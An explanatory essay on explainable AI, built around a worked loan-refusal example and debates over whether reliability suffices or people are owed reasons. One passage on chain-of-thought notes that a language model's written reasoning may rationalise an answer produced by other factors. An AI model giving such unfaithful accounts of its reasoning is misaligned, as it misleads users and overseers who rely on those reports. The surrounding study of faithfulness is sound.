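# When and why users and operators need explanations of AI system outputs

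## Who asks for an explanation, and what kinds there are

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on making the results of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which applied rules written by human specialists. These rules became so complex that users could no longer follow them. Interest faded and then revived around 2016. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives three causes for the revival: researchers needed tools for making sense of neural networks, the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial firms had come to see explanations as part of building safety-critical systems. A neural network derives its rules from data, as numbers that nobody can simply read as reasons.

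Suppose a bank uses a computer-generated credit score and turns down a loan applicant. The applicant wants to know why, whether the bank made a mistake, and what would get her a loan next time. The loan officer, who has to act on the score, wants to know whether to believe it in this case. The bank, which runs the system for thousands of applicants, wants to know whether it works across all of them and complies with the law. The engineer who built the system wants to know what to fix when the scores are wrong.

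The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom others make a decision with a system's help. The officer is the user, the bank is the operator ("deployer" in EU law) and the engineer is the developer. If the bank bought the system, there is also a vendor, which may not be the firm that developed it. The score is the system's output and the refusal is the decision. The decision doesn't always follow the score, since an officer with discretion might lend to someone with a low one.

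### What counts as an explanation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Miller found that such questions are nearly always contrastive: people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. An applicant who asks "why was I refused?" may want to know why they weren't approved, why their neighbour got a loan and they didn't, or why the bank lent to them last year but not this year. The right answers could be, respectively, a missed payment, the neighbour's higher income and a change in the bank's threshold. An explanation is therefore an account of why a system produced one output rather than another, given to a particular person for a purpose.

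A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or permitted. It doesn't have to describe how the decision was made. For example, a bank that refused a loan to someone who had missed a payment might point out that people who miss payments default more often. That could justify the refusal even if the missed payment had no effect on the applicant's score.

Interpretability is the degree to which people, usually developers, can understand how a model works inside. Many writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing, but Beaudouin and colleagues note that some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's understanding of the whole system and "explainability" for telling an end user about one decision. The distinction is useful because an engineer may understand a model that would baffle any applicant. Opacity is the lack of such understanding. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine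 thinks* traces it to secrecy, lack of technical skill, or the nature and scale of machine learning.

An explanation can also be wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what the model did). They imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. The telecoms company Orange gives the everyday example of a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away out of prejudice but blames the person's clothes. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so they want researchers to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

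### One refusal, worked through

The simplest credit score is a points table. Everyone starts at 30 points. The table adds 1 point for each €1,000 of yearly income and 5 for each year in the current job, and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. The bank approves at 60. Our applicant earns €30,000, has been in her job for 2 years and has missed one payment:

30 + 30 + 10 − 15 = 55

She is 5 points short. Anyone who can add can follow this explanation, and it is entirely faithful. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". The table is also a global explanation, which covers every applicant, while her sum is a local one.

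The sum does not yet show what counted most against her. A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame, and for that it needs a point of comparison. Take an average applicant with €36,000, 3 years in the job and no missed payments, who scores 81. For a model that only adds up weighted inputs, and on the assumption that the inputs are independent of one another, Lundberg and Lee's rule is

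attribution = weight × (this person's value − the average value)

| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of euros) | 30 | 36 | 1 | −6 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 5 | −5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −15 | −15 |

The shares add up to −26, the gap between 81 and 55, and the missed payment is the main reason for it. US law already requires something similar. A consumer-credit circular reproduced by Justia (2024) quotes a statute under which people must be told the key factors that lowered their credit score, "listed in the order of their importance". The ranking depends on the reference applicant, however. If that applicant had also missed one payment, the missed payment's share would be zero, even though the table would still deduct 15 points for it.

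A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions and uses a loan as an example. For our applicant, one counterfactual is an income of €35,000, which would bring her to 60. Another is a third year in the job, and a third is a clean payment record, which would give her 70. All three are true, but they have different uses. If the record of a missed payment is wrong, the third gives her grounds for contestation, which means arguing that the decision was mistaken. If the record is right, she needs recourse, which means accepting the decision and asking what to change to get a different one. She cannot undo a missed payment, but she may be able to stay in her job for another year.

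Telling her only that she scored 55 and needed 60 would give her neither. Under Regulation B, a US credit rule, it is not enough for a lender to say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The table doesn't answer the engineer's question either. It shows that a missed payment takes off 15 points, but not why it takes off 15 rather than 5. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018) distinguishes explanations of how a model used the attributes of a case from those that also cover how the model was derived from its training data and background knowledge. The second kind matters when someone has to work out where else the system will make the same mistake, but Sheh and Monteath found that researchers at the time largely neglected it.

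### Why a neural network is harder

In the points table, income has a single weight and affects every applicant's score in the same way. A neural network passes each input through layers of units that combine it with the others, so an extra €1,000 may help one applicant a good deal and another not at all. Wachter and colleagues trained a very small network, with 40 neurons in two hidden layers, to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs: race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. Even this network had 941 weights. Sheh and Monteath observe that printing out all of a network's weights would count as an explanation drawn from the decision process itself, but that nobody could use it for all but the most trivial problems. Researchers have therefore developed methods that work largely from outside, by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

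LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. For a loan, the software would generate many variations on the application, run each through the network and record the scores. It would then fit a short weighted sum to the results, counting the variations closest to the real application most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model that minimises

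(mismatch with the network near this case) + (complexity of the simple model)

This would roughly recover the weights 1, 5 and −15 from the points table, but for a network it gives weights that hold only for this applicant and similar ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An engineer can act on this finding. But Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 paper on uncertainty in LIME, adds that LIME's random sampling also makes its results uncertain.

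SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes its rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Here the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between this output and the average one. Dividing it is difficult because inputs interact. Suppose the bank takes off a further 10 points when someone has both a missed payment and less than three years in the job. Our applicant now scores 45. If we start from the average applicant and change job tenure first, tenure lowers the score by 5 points and the missed payment lowers it by 25. If we change the missed payment first, each lowers it by 15. SHAP averages over every order, which gives −10 for tenure and −20 for the missed payment, with income still at −6. Three inputs have 8 possible combinations, but 20 have over a million, so exact calculation soon becomes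 impractical and the software estimates the values from a sample. It also has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, commonly by drawing them from other people's data as if the inputs were independent, which can produce applicants who could not exist.

Counterfactual search looks for a nearby input that gives a different result, without changing the model. Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum of two terms, which measure how far the new output is from the desired one and how far the new input is from the real one. They increase the weight on the output term until the new output is close enough to the target. Their version steers the search with the network's gradients, the rates at which its output responds to small changes in each input, but the person who receives the answer doesn't need to know any of this.

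The advice depends on how one chooses to measure "near". Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies among people, then add up the results, which tends to favour changing only a few things. If applicants' incomes typically lie €10,000 from the median and their job tenures four years from it, our applicant's extra €5,000 counts as half a unit and her extra year as a quarter, so the search would return the extra year. With a cruder measure, their law-school experiment produced students whose race, coded as 0 or 1, was 0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the experiment gave students with real grade averages of 2.7 and 3.7 new averages of 8.4 and −1.6. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, because the nearest one may be of no use to them.

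### Explanations in words

The first form of explanation most users now see is a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model, the system behind a chatbot, writes before or with its answer. Given our applicant's file, a model might write that her income is modest, that she is fairly new in her job and that she has missed a payment, and then recommend refusal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers introduced the technique primarily to improve models' performance on reasoning tasks, with explaining the answer as a secondary use.

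Sun notes that in some systems the model settles on an answer first and then writes a reason for it. With a chain of thought, the model generates the steps from the question, then the answer from the question and the steps together, so the steps can influence the answer. They may still rationalise an answer that other factors produced. A points table shows the actual arithmetic behind a score, but a fluent paragraph about a loan application can look just as complete and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether such an explanation is faithful.

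### Who needs which

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interpretable to Whom?* that asking whether a system is interpretable requires specifying to whom. One of their scenarios is a loan application, where they use "operator" for the employee at the counter rather than for the bank. They also include the authorities that may examine the system later. For a refused loan, the needs differ roughly as follows.

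| Who | Question | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant (affected person) | Why was I refused, was it a mistake, and what can I change? | The main reasons in her own case, and changes open to her |
| Loan officer (user) | Should I act on this score? | The inputs that drove it, so that wrong or missing facts stand out |
| Bank (operator) | Does the system work across all applicants, and lawfully? | Test results, an overall account of the model, and reasons it can give to applicants |
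| Engineer (developer) | What do I fix? | An understanding of the model's inner workings and its training data |
| Regulator or ombudsman | Did the bank follow the rules? | Past outputs, and records of how the bank reached its decisions |

An explanation that helps one person may be useless to another. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. An engineer debugging the car would need more than that message, such as logs that would be of no use to the driver.

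The rows also overlap. A bank that builds its own system is both developer and operator, and someone planning a drive with a phone app is both the user and the person affected. *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, a 2021 framework for sorting these needs, criticises role-based schemes for treating roles as fairly fixed and for conflating expertise with need. An auditor, for example, may want as much detail as an engineer without having the engineer's training. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), a study of industry practitioners, likewise found that needs changed between planning, building and deploying a model. Interests can conflict, too. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a lender may fear that an applicant who understands the score too well will game it.

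Asking people what they want is not enough either. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) warns that users tend to accept any explanation they are offered because it seems to have no downside, even though explanations can add to their mental load. Surveys that offer people explanations will therefore tend to overstate the need for them.

Writers on AI disagree about which of these needs, if any, makes an explanation necessary. Some hold that a system with a good record in proper tests can do without an account of how it works. Others argue that people are owed reasons for decisions that affect them, however accurate the system is. A more practical view is that users need only what lets them check an output before acting on it. Still others think developers need explanations most, because it is hard to repair a system without knowing why it fails.

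## The view that proven reliability is enough

A bank can test a credit-scoring system without knowing how it works by running it on several thousand past borrowers and counting how often its scores correctly predicted who repaid. If the system does better than the bank's loan officers, rejecting it because nobody can explain its scores would mean more bad loans and more refusals of people who would have repaid.

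In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) criticises this reasoning and calls it outcome-based, because it treats a way of making decisions as justified if it leads to the right result often enough. Buijsman compares it with John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a procedure is just if it usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent, even though some verdicts are wrong.

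### When a system needs no explanation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) say that an explanation is unnecessary if errors have no significant consequences, or if the problem is so well studied and the system so thoroughly validated in real use that people trust it even though it isn't perfect. Their examples are systems that serve adverts, sort post by postal code and keep aircraft from colliding. A badly chosen advert does little harm, but a mid-air collision does so much that only validation can justify doing without explanations in that case.

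They argue that the need for an explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that nobody can fully state what the system should achieve, and so nobody can fully test it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. For example, engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is. They can't do the same for situations that nobody thought of when testing a self-driving car, or for a medical system that aims to control patients' cholesterol but ignores whether they will stick to the treatment.

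Credit scoring is a mixed case. Repayment is easy to measure, but the bank observes it only for people who got a loan, so it never learns whether it was right to refuse our applicant. Fairness is harder to measure, and Doshi-Velez and Kim use loan approval as their example of a task where people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to build into a system.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

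In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that proven reliability is enough in medicine. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. By then they had also used lithium to stabilise patients' mood for half a century, though its mechanism remained uncertain.

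Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London therefore considers careful testing more important than explanation wherever people know little about the underlying causes. Choosing a less accurate system because doctors can interpret it would leave more diseases undiagnosed and send more patients for needless tests.

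London asks for extensive testing in return. Developers should test a system on several datasets, and researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' health. Regulators should limit it to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, and someone should keep checking it as clinical practice changes. A model that accurately predicts pneumonia deaths under existing care, such as one that rated asthma patients as low-risk, may be unsuitable for deciding who needs that care.

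### What "reliable" has to mean

A good test record could be luck, or could hold only in the hospital that ran the test. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a fuller account of reliability, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's outputs if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma imagine dose-AI, an opaque system that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because dose-AI is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation.

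The formal version compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has been lucky so far:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable system that got its first results right by luck)

A short run of good results can't tell these two systems apart, so Durán and Jongsma look for four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, in which developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data
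- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on the core features of the model or on some poor simplification in it
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the judgement of experts in the field

On this view, reliability requires more than a high test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure doesn't indicate criminality. Reliability also varies from place to place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

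A system that is right most of the time may make minor errors or severe ones. Two AI systems that recommend drug doses could both be right 98% of the time, but one that is slightly off in the remaining cases is much safer than one that recommends a tenfold overdose.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can take the place of proven reliability. Software that explains an opaque model may produce a heat map or a decision tree, but people then need a reason to believe that this explanation matches the model. If the explaining software is also opaque, they have the same problem with it. This argument seems hasty, because people can sometimes check an explanation directly, by changing an input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Durán and Jongsma later count transparency as a further sign of reliability, though not a sufficient one.

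They also don't think that doctors should simply do what a reliable system recommends. Suppose a system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction and both put safety first. The system's reliability justifies believing the prediction, but doctors still have to weigh the risks and the patient's values before they act. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning across the sciences, again as a theory of when people are justified in believing an output.

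### Explanation as a means to something else

Someone might accept all this and still want explanations for a particular purpose. Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, replies that an explanation is only one possible way to achieve that purpose. She considers three reasons people give for wanting explanations.

The first is justification, since a loan officer may want grounds for acting on a score. Krishnan answers, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that the system's reliability provides those grounds. An account of what happened inside the network might not help. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes Krishnan comparing this to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons are firing.

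A regulator may instead want explanations to catch discrimination. Buijsman reports Krishnan's answer that the regulator can compare outcomes between groups, and that developers can correct a bias without being able to interpret the model. For a bank, this could mean comparing how often the system refuses men and women, and how often it is wrong about each. But the method works only for groups that someone has thought to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that developers may build word embeddings, which represent words as numbers, without intending any gender bias, and discover only afterwards that the data contained it.

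Users also have to reconcile the system's output with their own judgement. Krishnan suggests that to do this, they only need to know which inputs the system used. A loan officer who knows that the score doesn't take job offers into account can give extra weight to an applicant's signed contract for a better-paid job. This works when the officer has information that wasn't given to the system. If both use the same facts but reach different conclusions, a list of inputs won't show which is wrong. Buijsman is sceptical because, in experiments, even showing users how much each input mattered has done little to improve their decisions.

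### Which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the requirement to explain should apply to decisions rather than to systems. We expect people to be able to explain only some of their decisions, depending on the context and the harm a decision might do. A rule that all AI must be explainable would therefore deprive people of many harmless uses. Robbins accepts that a loan refusal does need an explanation.

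An explanation of a loan refusal is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable. If a bank learns that skin colour affected a score, it can object because it knows that skin colour shouldn't count. But if the bank already has a list of acceptable considerations, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. Buijsman calls this problem a "Catch-22" in an earlier review. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation. He therefore accepts a good record as enough for a weather forecast, but not for refusing a loan.

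However, people can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A bank may be sure that income, job tenure and missed payments are fair considerations but not know whether a missed payment should lower the score by 15 points or 5, or whether the drop should be larger when someone is new in a job. Machine learning can estimate this from past loans. An explanation could then help the bank check that only these factors had affected the score.

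### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. A recruiter may not know why one candidate made a better impression than another, and the reasons she gives afterwards may not be the ones that influenced her choice.

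Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives the argument two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Zerilli and colleagues are more cautious than this version suggests, since they agree that explainability is important and object mainly to how much of it critics demand.

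Even if the first premise is true, the second doesn't obviously follow. One loan officer's hidden prejudice affects the applicants that officer handles, while a flaw in the bank's scoring system can affect every applicant. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard on other grounds. They argue that when a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, people need an explanation of its design to understand the faulty behaviour. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. "I thought it was a traffic light" would be a good explanation from a human driver, but an engineer who has to stop the software from repeating the mistake needs to know why it confused the two.

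Buijsman adds that human explanations are useful even when they are imperfect, because other people can judge them. If a recruiter explains why they rejected someone, a colleague can disagree with the reason, whereas a colleague who sees only a score can disagree only with the result.

### An accurate system and an accurate decision

Buijsman's main objection grants that outcomes are what matter. In high-stakes settings a system usually advises a person, who then decides, so its accuracy is not the accuracy of the decision. For a decision with one right answer, the two are related like this:

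decision accuracy = (share of outputs that are right × share of those the user follows) + (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those the user puts right)

A user's error recovery is the share of the system's wrong outputs that she corrects. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time, and an alert user follows 95% of its right outputs and corrects 60% of its wrong ones. About 86% of the decisions will be right. Suppose a system with 85% accuracy makes the same user complacent, so that she follows 98% of its right outputs but corrects only 10% of its wrong ones. Just under 85% of the decisions will then be right, which is slightly worse than with the less accurate system.

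Buijsman describes a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one, and they spent less time and made fewer clicks. More experienced recruiters performed better with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one, and worse still with one that was always right. Buijsman says they were more likely to think independently. The overall result may therefore reflect both recruiters who paid too little attention and recruiters who overrode a system they should have followed.

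People can also ignore good advice. Buijsman reports that Schemmer and colleagues (2023) paid participants for each hotel review they correctly judged to be genuine or deceptive. Participants answered first on their own, then saw the output of a system that was 86% accurate and could change their minds. They were right 55.5% of the time before seeing it and 53.9% after. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their first answer 72% of the time.

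Stubbornness explains why they didn't improve, but not why they got slightly worse. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, and they had switched at random in the other 28% of disagreements, they would have reached about 64%. Either they switched in the wrong cases, or the system was less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall. Either way, the system's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well people did with its help.

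Telling users how accurate a system is doesn't solve the problem. In a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, again as Buijsman reports it, people told that a model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told it was 60% accurate agreed with it 75% of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had more effect. Agreement settled at around 75% when people saw the model get 55% right, and at 85–90% when they saw it get everything right. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because people may reach the same answer on their own. Buijsman also notes that the study did not report how accurate the final decisions were.

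A larger study from 2023, of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, had mixed results. Consultants given GPT-4, then a leading language model, did 40% better on product innovation than those without it, but 23% worse on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context. Those who were briefly trained to use the model did worse on the business problem than those who weren't. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its answers more readily.

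These studies support Buijsman's claim that a system's accuracy isn't a measure of decision quality, but they give less support to the further claim that explanations are the remedy. An employer might instead change the training, or have people record their own judgement before they see the output. Buijsman suggests that the usual kinds of explanation have helped so little in experiments because they don't give users a real understanding of the system.

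Buijsman also argues that results over time depend on how well people can correct mistakes, which a system's accuracy at launch doesn't measure. The moon's colour and shape made the cause of Tesla's error easy to guess, but other errors are subtler, and knowing their cause could lead to better repairs. Buijsman admits that this may be partly wishful thinking, since developers often have few ways to change a system's behaviour beyond retraining it on different data.

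Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results, despite these difficulties, than a less accurate process that people can explain, no outcome-based argument against the system remains. But Buijsman doubts that such results will be easy to achieve where people must either follow an output or actively disagree with it, and would rather give systems roles further from the final decision.

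That question needs to be tested in trials of people and systems together. London had already asked for such trials, and Durán and Jongsma had noted that an accurate system can still make experts' decisions worse. Buijsman's objection is therefore much stronger against someone who relies on a test score than against someone with good evidence from use. The bank could gather that evidence by giving the opaque score to half its loan officers and the points table to the other half. It would also have to lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, to count wrongful refusals as well as bad loans. If the opaque score did better on both counts, and no group of applicants fared worse, anyone who still objected to it would need a reason other than its results.

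## The view that people are owed reasons for decisions about them

Suppose the bank runs that trial and the opaque score does better on every measure. The bank still can't tell our applicant why it turned her down, and several philosophers think that gives her grounds for complaint.

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the example of IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to rate schoolteachers. The city used the ratings to help decide whom to fire, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure that it couldn't explain.

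Without describing the inside of the model, the city could have published what IMPACT was for, what data it used, how often it was wrong and how teachers such as Bax could appeal. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò proposed a framework along these lines in *Transparency as design publicity* (2020), and Buijsman proposed another in 2024. As Buijsman describes them, both would tell people what a system's goals are, how its developers turned those goals into technical specifications, and how well it meets them, including its biases and how well human oversight and appeals work. If this design information is enough, people don't need to be told how the model reached its output.

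### Planning ahead

Vredenburgh bases the right to an explanation on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and get mistakes corrected afterwards. Josef K., the hero of Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these. He never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he could not have avoided punishment and cannot contest it. Vredenburgh thinks the interest is weighty wherever an institution has power over people who can't reasonably avoid it. Such institutions include courts, welfare offices, and private institutions that distribute things people can hardly do without.

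*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) uses a thought experiment to isolate the concern about planning. Every application for a government job goes through a system called GOV-1, which selects better candidates than any team of people or any rival system. It is fair, the public trusts it, and candidates can ask for a different, non-AI system to reconsider their applications. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to go abroad on an exchange, work for higher grades or keep her role in the student union. She also can't sensibly weigh that career against starting a family or learning the sitar. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives through deliberate action, even when a system has no other fault.

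The student already has most of the design information about GOV-1, including its purpose, its questions, its excellent record and the route of appeal. She still can't plan, because she doesn't know which changes in her answers would reliably change the result. Seeing inside the network wouldn't help her either, since, as Vaassen points out, a list of the nodes that an application activated would be a true explanation but a useless one.

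Researchers can look for such patterns from outside the system by recording many inputs and outputs. Not all the patterns they find will be worth reporting. Vaassen imagines a case where a Twitter handle without numerals slightly improves the chances of one narrow group of candidates, while a university degree is essential for almost everyone. Only the degree requirement is worth planning around. These methods may also leave out what produced the decision, or present a correlation as a cause. Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves out details, and that researchers have to establish for each system whether the method gives the right explanations. People would also need several realistic options, because a change that is small for one person may be impossible for another.

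Under Vaassen's approach, the bank would tell our applicant that a third year in her job would add 5 points to her score. Vredenburgh would instead have the bank tell her the relevant rules and what generally makes people more likely to repay, partly to discourage gaming. For example, if a university ranking counts sports facilities as a sign of student welfare, universities may build gyms without making students any better off. But general advice about repayment could mislead an applicant if the score doesn't follow it closely, so she would also need to know what changes the score.

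### Putting mistakes right

In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in the US and got none of them, although he was qualified. Each application involved a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a federal discrimination complaint.

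Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness isn't enough and that people also need explanations, because most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that employers use such scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the scores are a doubtful sign of it. To see that she has grounds for complaint, she needs to know the rule and the employer's main reasons for it. Design information can supply both, since it covers what a system is for and why its developers built it as they did.

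People can sometimes challenge a decision when they know only the general rule behind it. The Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in benefits. It estimated each person's fortnightly earnings by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year. Someone with seasonal work might have earned nothing for months, but the system assumed a steady income and demanded repayment. Vredenburgh notes that once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own case.

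That worked because Robodebt applied one crude rule to everybody. A neural network may have no such rule to publish. Suppose a bank tells people that its score rises with income and steady employment and falls with missed payments. Our applicant would not learn from this that people with both a missed payment and a short time in the job lose a further 10 points. Buijsman therefore thinks that design information lets people challenge a system as a whole but leaves them poorly placed to challenge a single decision. For example, an applicant who knows that 5% of refusals are mistaken can't tell whether hers is one of them.

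### Power and the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that those who govern owe explanations primarily to the political community. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens cannot find out whether it follows proper procedures or has the right to rule. He argues that such a state could not be legitimate, because legitimacy requires that reasonably competent citizens be able to establish how officials use power over them and who authorised it. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.

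One of Lazar's examples is a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. If one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you didn't drop, the constable can't show any authority to do so. In his view, the town meant to give the constables authority but failed.

Because the duty is to the public, it doesn't require officials to explain every decision. They must be able to give an explanation when people ask for one, and an account of the whole system is often enough. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and which people were responsible for what, and most of this is information about the system's design. Lazar also says explicitly that citizens don't need detailed explanations of how complex models work.

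Some of Lazar's demands go further. He wants to know whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed a decision, whether developers chose arbitrarily between equally accurate models that would have treated someone differently, and whether a system relies on things that really matter to the decision. Developers can test for much of this without understanding the network's inner workings, but they could not learn it from a good overall error rate.

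Lazar also answers London's argument that accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients can accept a treatment that nobody understands because trials can measure how well it works, because they have reason to trust their doctors, and because doctors and patients want the same thing. Outside medicine, these conditions often don't hold. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a system predicts another arrest, nobody can find out whether the defendant would have been arrested if released. A bank can test its refusals by lending to a random sample of applicants, but a court could hardly release defendants at random. Lazar also thinks we have reason to object to how someone holds power even when it produces good results, just as we have reason to overthrow a wise and kindly dictator.

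This argument is strongest against governments. It is weaker against one bank among many, because a refused applicant can try elsewhere and the bank's lending policy hardly amounts to governing her. It becomes stronger if most banks buy the same score. Lazar makes this point about COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The head of the firm that makes COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

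### Decisions that doctors and patients share

London's case for accuracy is most persuasive in medicine, but Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that even there a doctor must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. Patients who doubt an upsetting diagnosis may refuse treatment unless the doctor can give reasons for the diagnosis. Patients choosing between treatments can't give informed consent without knowing why the doctor recommends one of them. They may also be more willing to tolerate side effects if they understand why they are having the treatment.

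Chan thinks doctors may use opaque systems in two situations. They may use one as a "co-pilot" if they can confirm its suggestions independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker. They may also use one, with the patient's consent, when the outlook is so poor that the patient has little to lose.

London gives the example of lithium, which doctors prescribe without knowing how it works. Chan replies that doctors still know why they are prescribing it to a particular patient. They know about the patient's unstable moods, and they can look up who took part in the trials and how often the drug worked. With an opaque system, they don't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

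The reply is only partly convincing. If researchers had tested the system itself in a trial, doctors could look up who took part and how they fared, just as they can for lithium. But they still couldn't say why the system recommended one treatment over another for a particular patient. That matters when the choice depends on what the patient values. Chan discusses the worry that a system might rank treatments by how long they prolong life, even if a patient would accept a shorter life with less suffering. To notice this, though, the patient needs to know what goal the developers gave the system and what each treatment is likely to do, neither of which requires an account of how the model works.

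*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* proposes instead that patients should decide whether and how doctors use advanced AI in their care, and that those who accept it take on some responsibility for the result. Patients could then choose a more accurate but unexplained answer, which Chan's rule would often forbid. However, they would be consenting to something that neither they nor their doctors fully understand.

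### What the right would cost

Explanations have to be both true and understandable to be useful, and Vredenburgh recognises that these aims can conflict. A simple account of a complex system may be wrong, and an accurate one may be too complicated for anyone but an expert. Writing a separate explanation for each person could cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can help them use the description.

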